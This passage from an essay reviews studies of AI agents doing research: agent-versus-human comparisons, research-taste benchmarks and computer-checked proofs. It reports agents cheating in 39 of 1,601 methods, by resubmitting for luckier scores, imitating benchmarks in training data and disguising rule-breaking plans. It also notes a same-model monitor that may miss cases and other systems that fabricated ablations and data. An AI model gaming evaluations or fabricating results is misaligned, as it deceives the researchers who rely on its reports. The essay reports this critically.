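| Revision after seeing a score | Yes | No |
| Time | Up to 48 hours for a team of five agents | Up to eight hours per idea |
| Cost per hour | About $4 | $150 |

The agents could learn from results, and they also had a statistical advantage. Even if 150 methods were all equally good, the best score among them would be about 2.6 standard deviations of the measurement noise above the true value, compared with about one for the best of four. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. A fairer one would give the researchers two days to run their ideas, look at the scores and try again.

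The study does much better on disclosure. The team counted 1,601 methods, found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%), and released its code and benchmarks. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor could have missed some cases, particularly since the same Claude model that powered the agents also made the final check on suspicious cases.

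*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic project with a similar outcome. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and they outperformed human researchers. Anthropic reports that nine agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. Both problems had a score that a computer could calculate within minutes or hours, but much research has no such score.

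### Choosing what to work on

Current models do much less well when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the ratings differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers preferred the higher-rated proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

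With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points. But the human estimate is, if anything, too low for a fair comparison, because it assumes that a different person scores each proposal, while the models saw both side by side. When Baig and colleagues used only the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it must have done worse than guessing on the other 18, where both proposals addressed the same question, getting only about four right. Baig and colleagues suspect that in these cases the models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question, and too little to whether it is good research.

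Agreeing with experts isn't the same as being right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the topics and tasks that each field went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches. Experts who didn't know where the proposals came from rated the ones with no human counterpart lowest, which suggests that most of these were weaker ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed.

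Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, found that models often preferred different next steps from those a paper's authors proposed. The models tended to favour scaling a result up or testing whether it generalises, and different models shared some of these preferences. If many laboratories used such systems to choose projects, they might choose similar ones.

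Models are improving quickly at designing experiments once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much compute a model needs to match the best of at least two human experts on each of eight research tasks. A model that needs half as much compute as the expert gets a multiplier of two. The multiplier for the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This is a good comparison with humans, but outsiders can't check the scores because the tasks are kept secret to keep them out of training data.

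Poor judgement about proposals may matter less when they can be tested quickly. Chen and colleagues also ran their agents 30 times with a human idea as the starting point and 30 times without, and the results were about the same. An agent that can test 150 methods in two days can recover from a bad first idea more easily than a researcher who has planned a year-long project around one.

Trial and error also requires a reliable way to recognise failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that hard-to-check research can look convincing yet contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice.

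### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics largely avoids this problem, because a computer can check a proof. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the announcement of a proof via Claude in Lean, a language in which software verifies each step. OpenAI's models had already helped to solve other long-standing problems by the time the company launched GPT-6 Astra, which also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

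The number of failed attempts before a valid proof doesn't affect its validity, only its cost and how reliably the system could repeat the result. The comparison with humans is also about as demanding as possible, since generations of mathematicians had far more time to work on the same problem. People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

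### What the later results mean for Zochi and Carl

Nobody now needs an accepted conference paper to show that AI systems can do original research, because the proofs and Anthropic's benchmark results are much better evidence. But those results come from newer models, so they don't show what AI systems could do in 2025. On TasteVal's trend, the best models of October 2026 would have a multiplier about 14 times that of the best models in May 2025, when Intology announced the ACL acceptance, though uncertainty in the recent trend means the figure could be anywhere from about 6 to 80. A task that is routine for Claude in late 2026 could easily have been too hard for Zochi or Carl.

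The failures of other systems don't refute the companies' claims either. Jr. AI Scientist made up ablations and AI Scientist-v2 made up data, but Zochi and Carl were designed differently and may have had better safeguards. If Intology still has the version of Zochi that wrote Tempest, and the language models it used are still available, the company could give it 20 new research areas and publish every draft. A few doctoral students could work on the same areas, and outside researchers could rerun Zochi's experiments and the students'.
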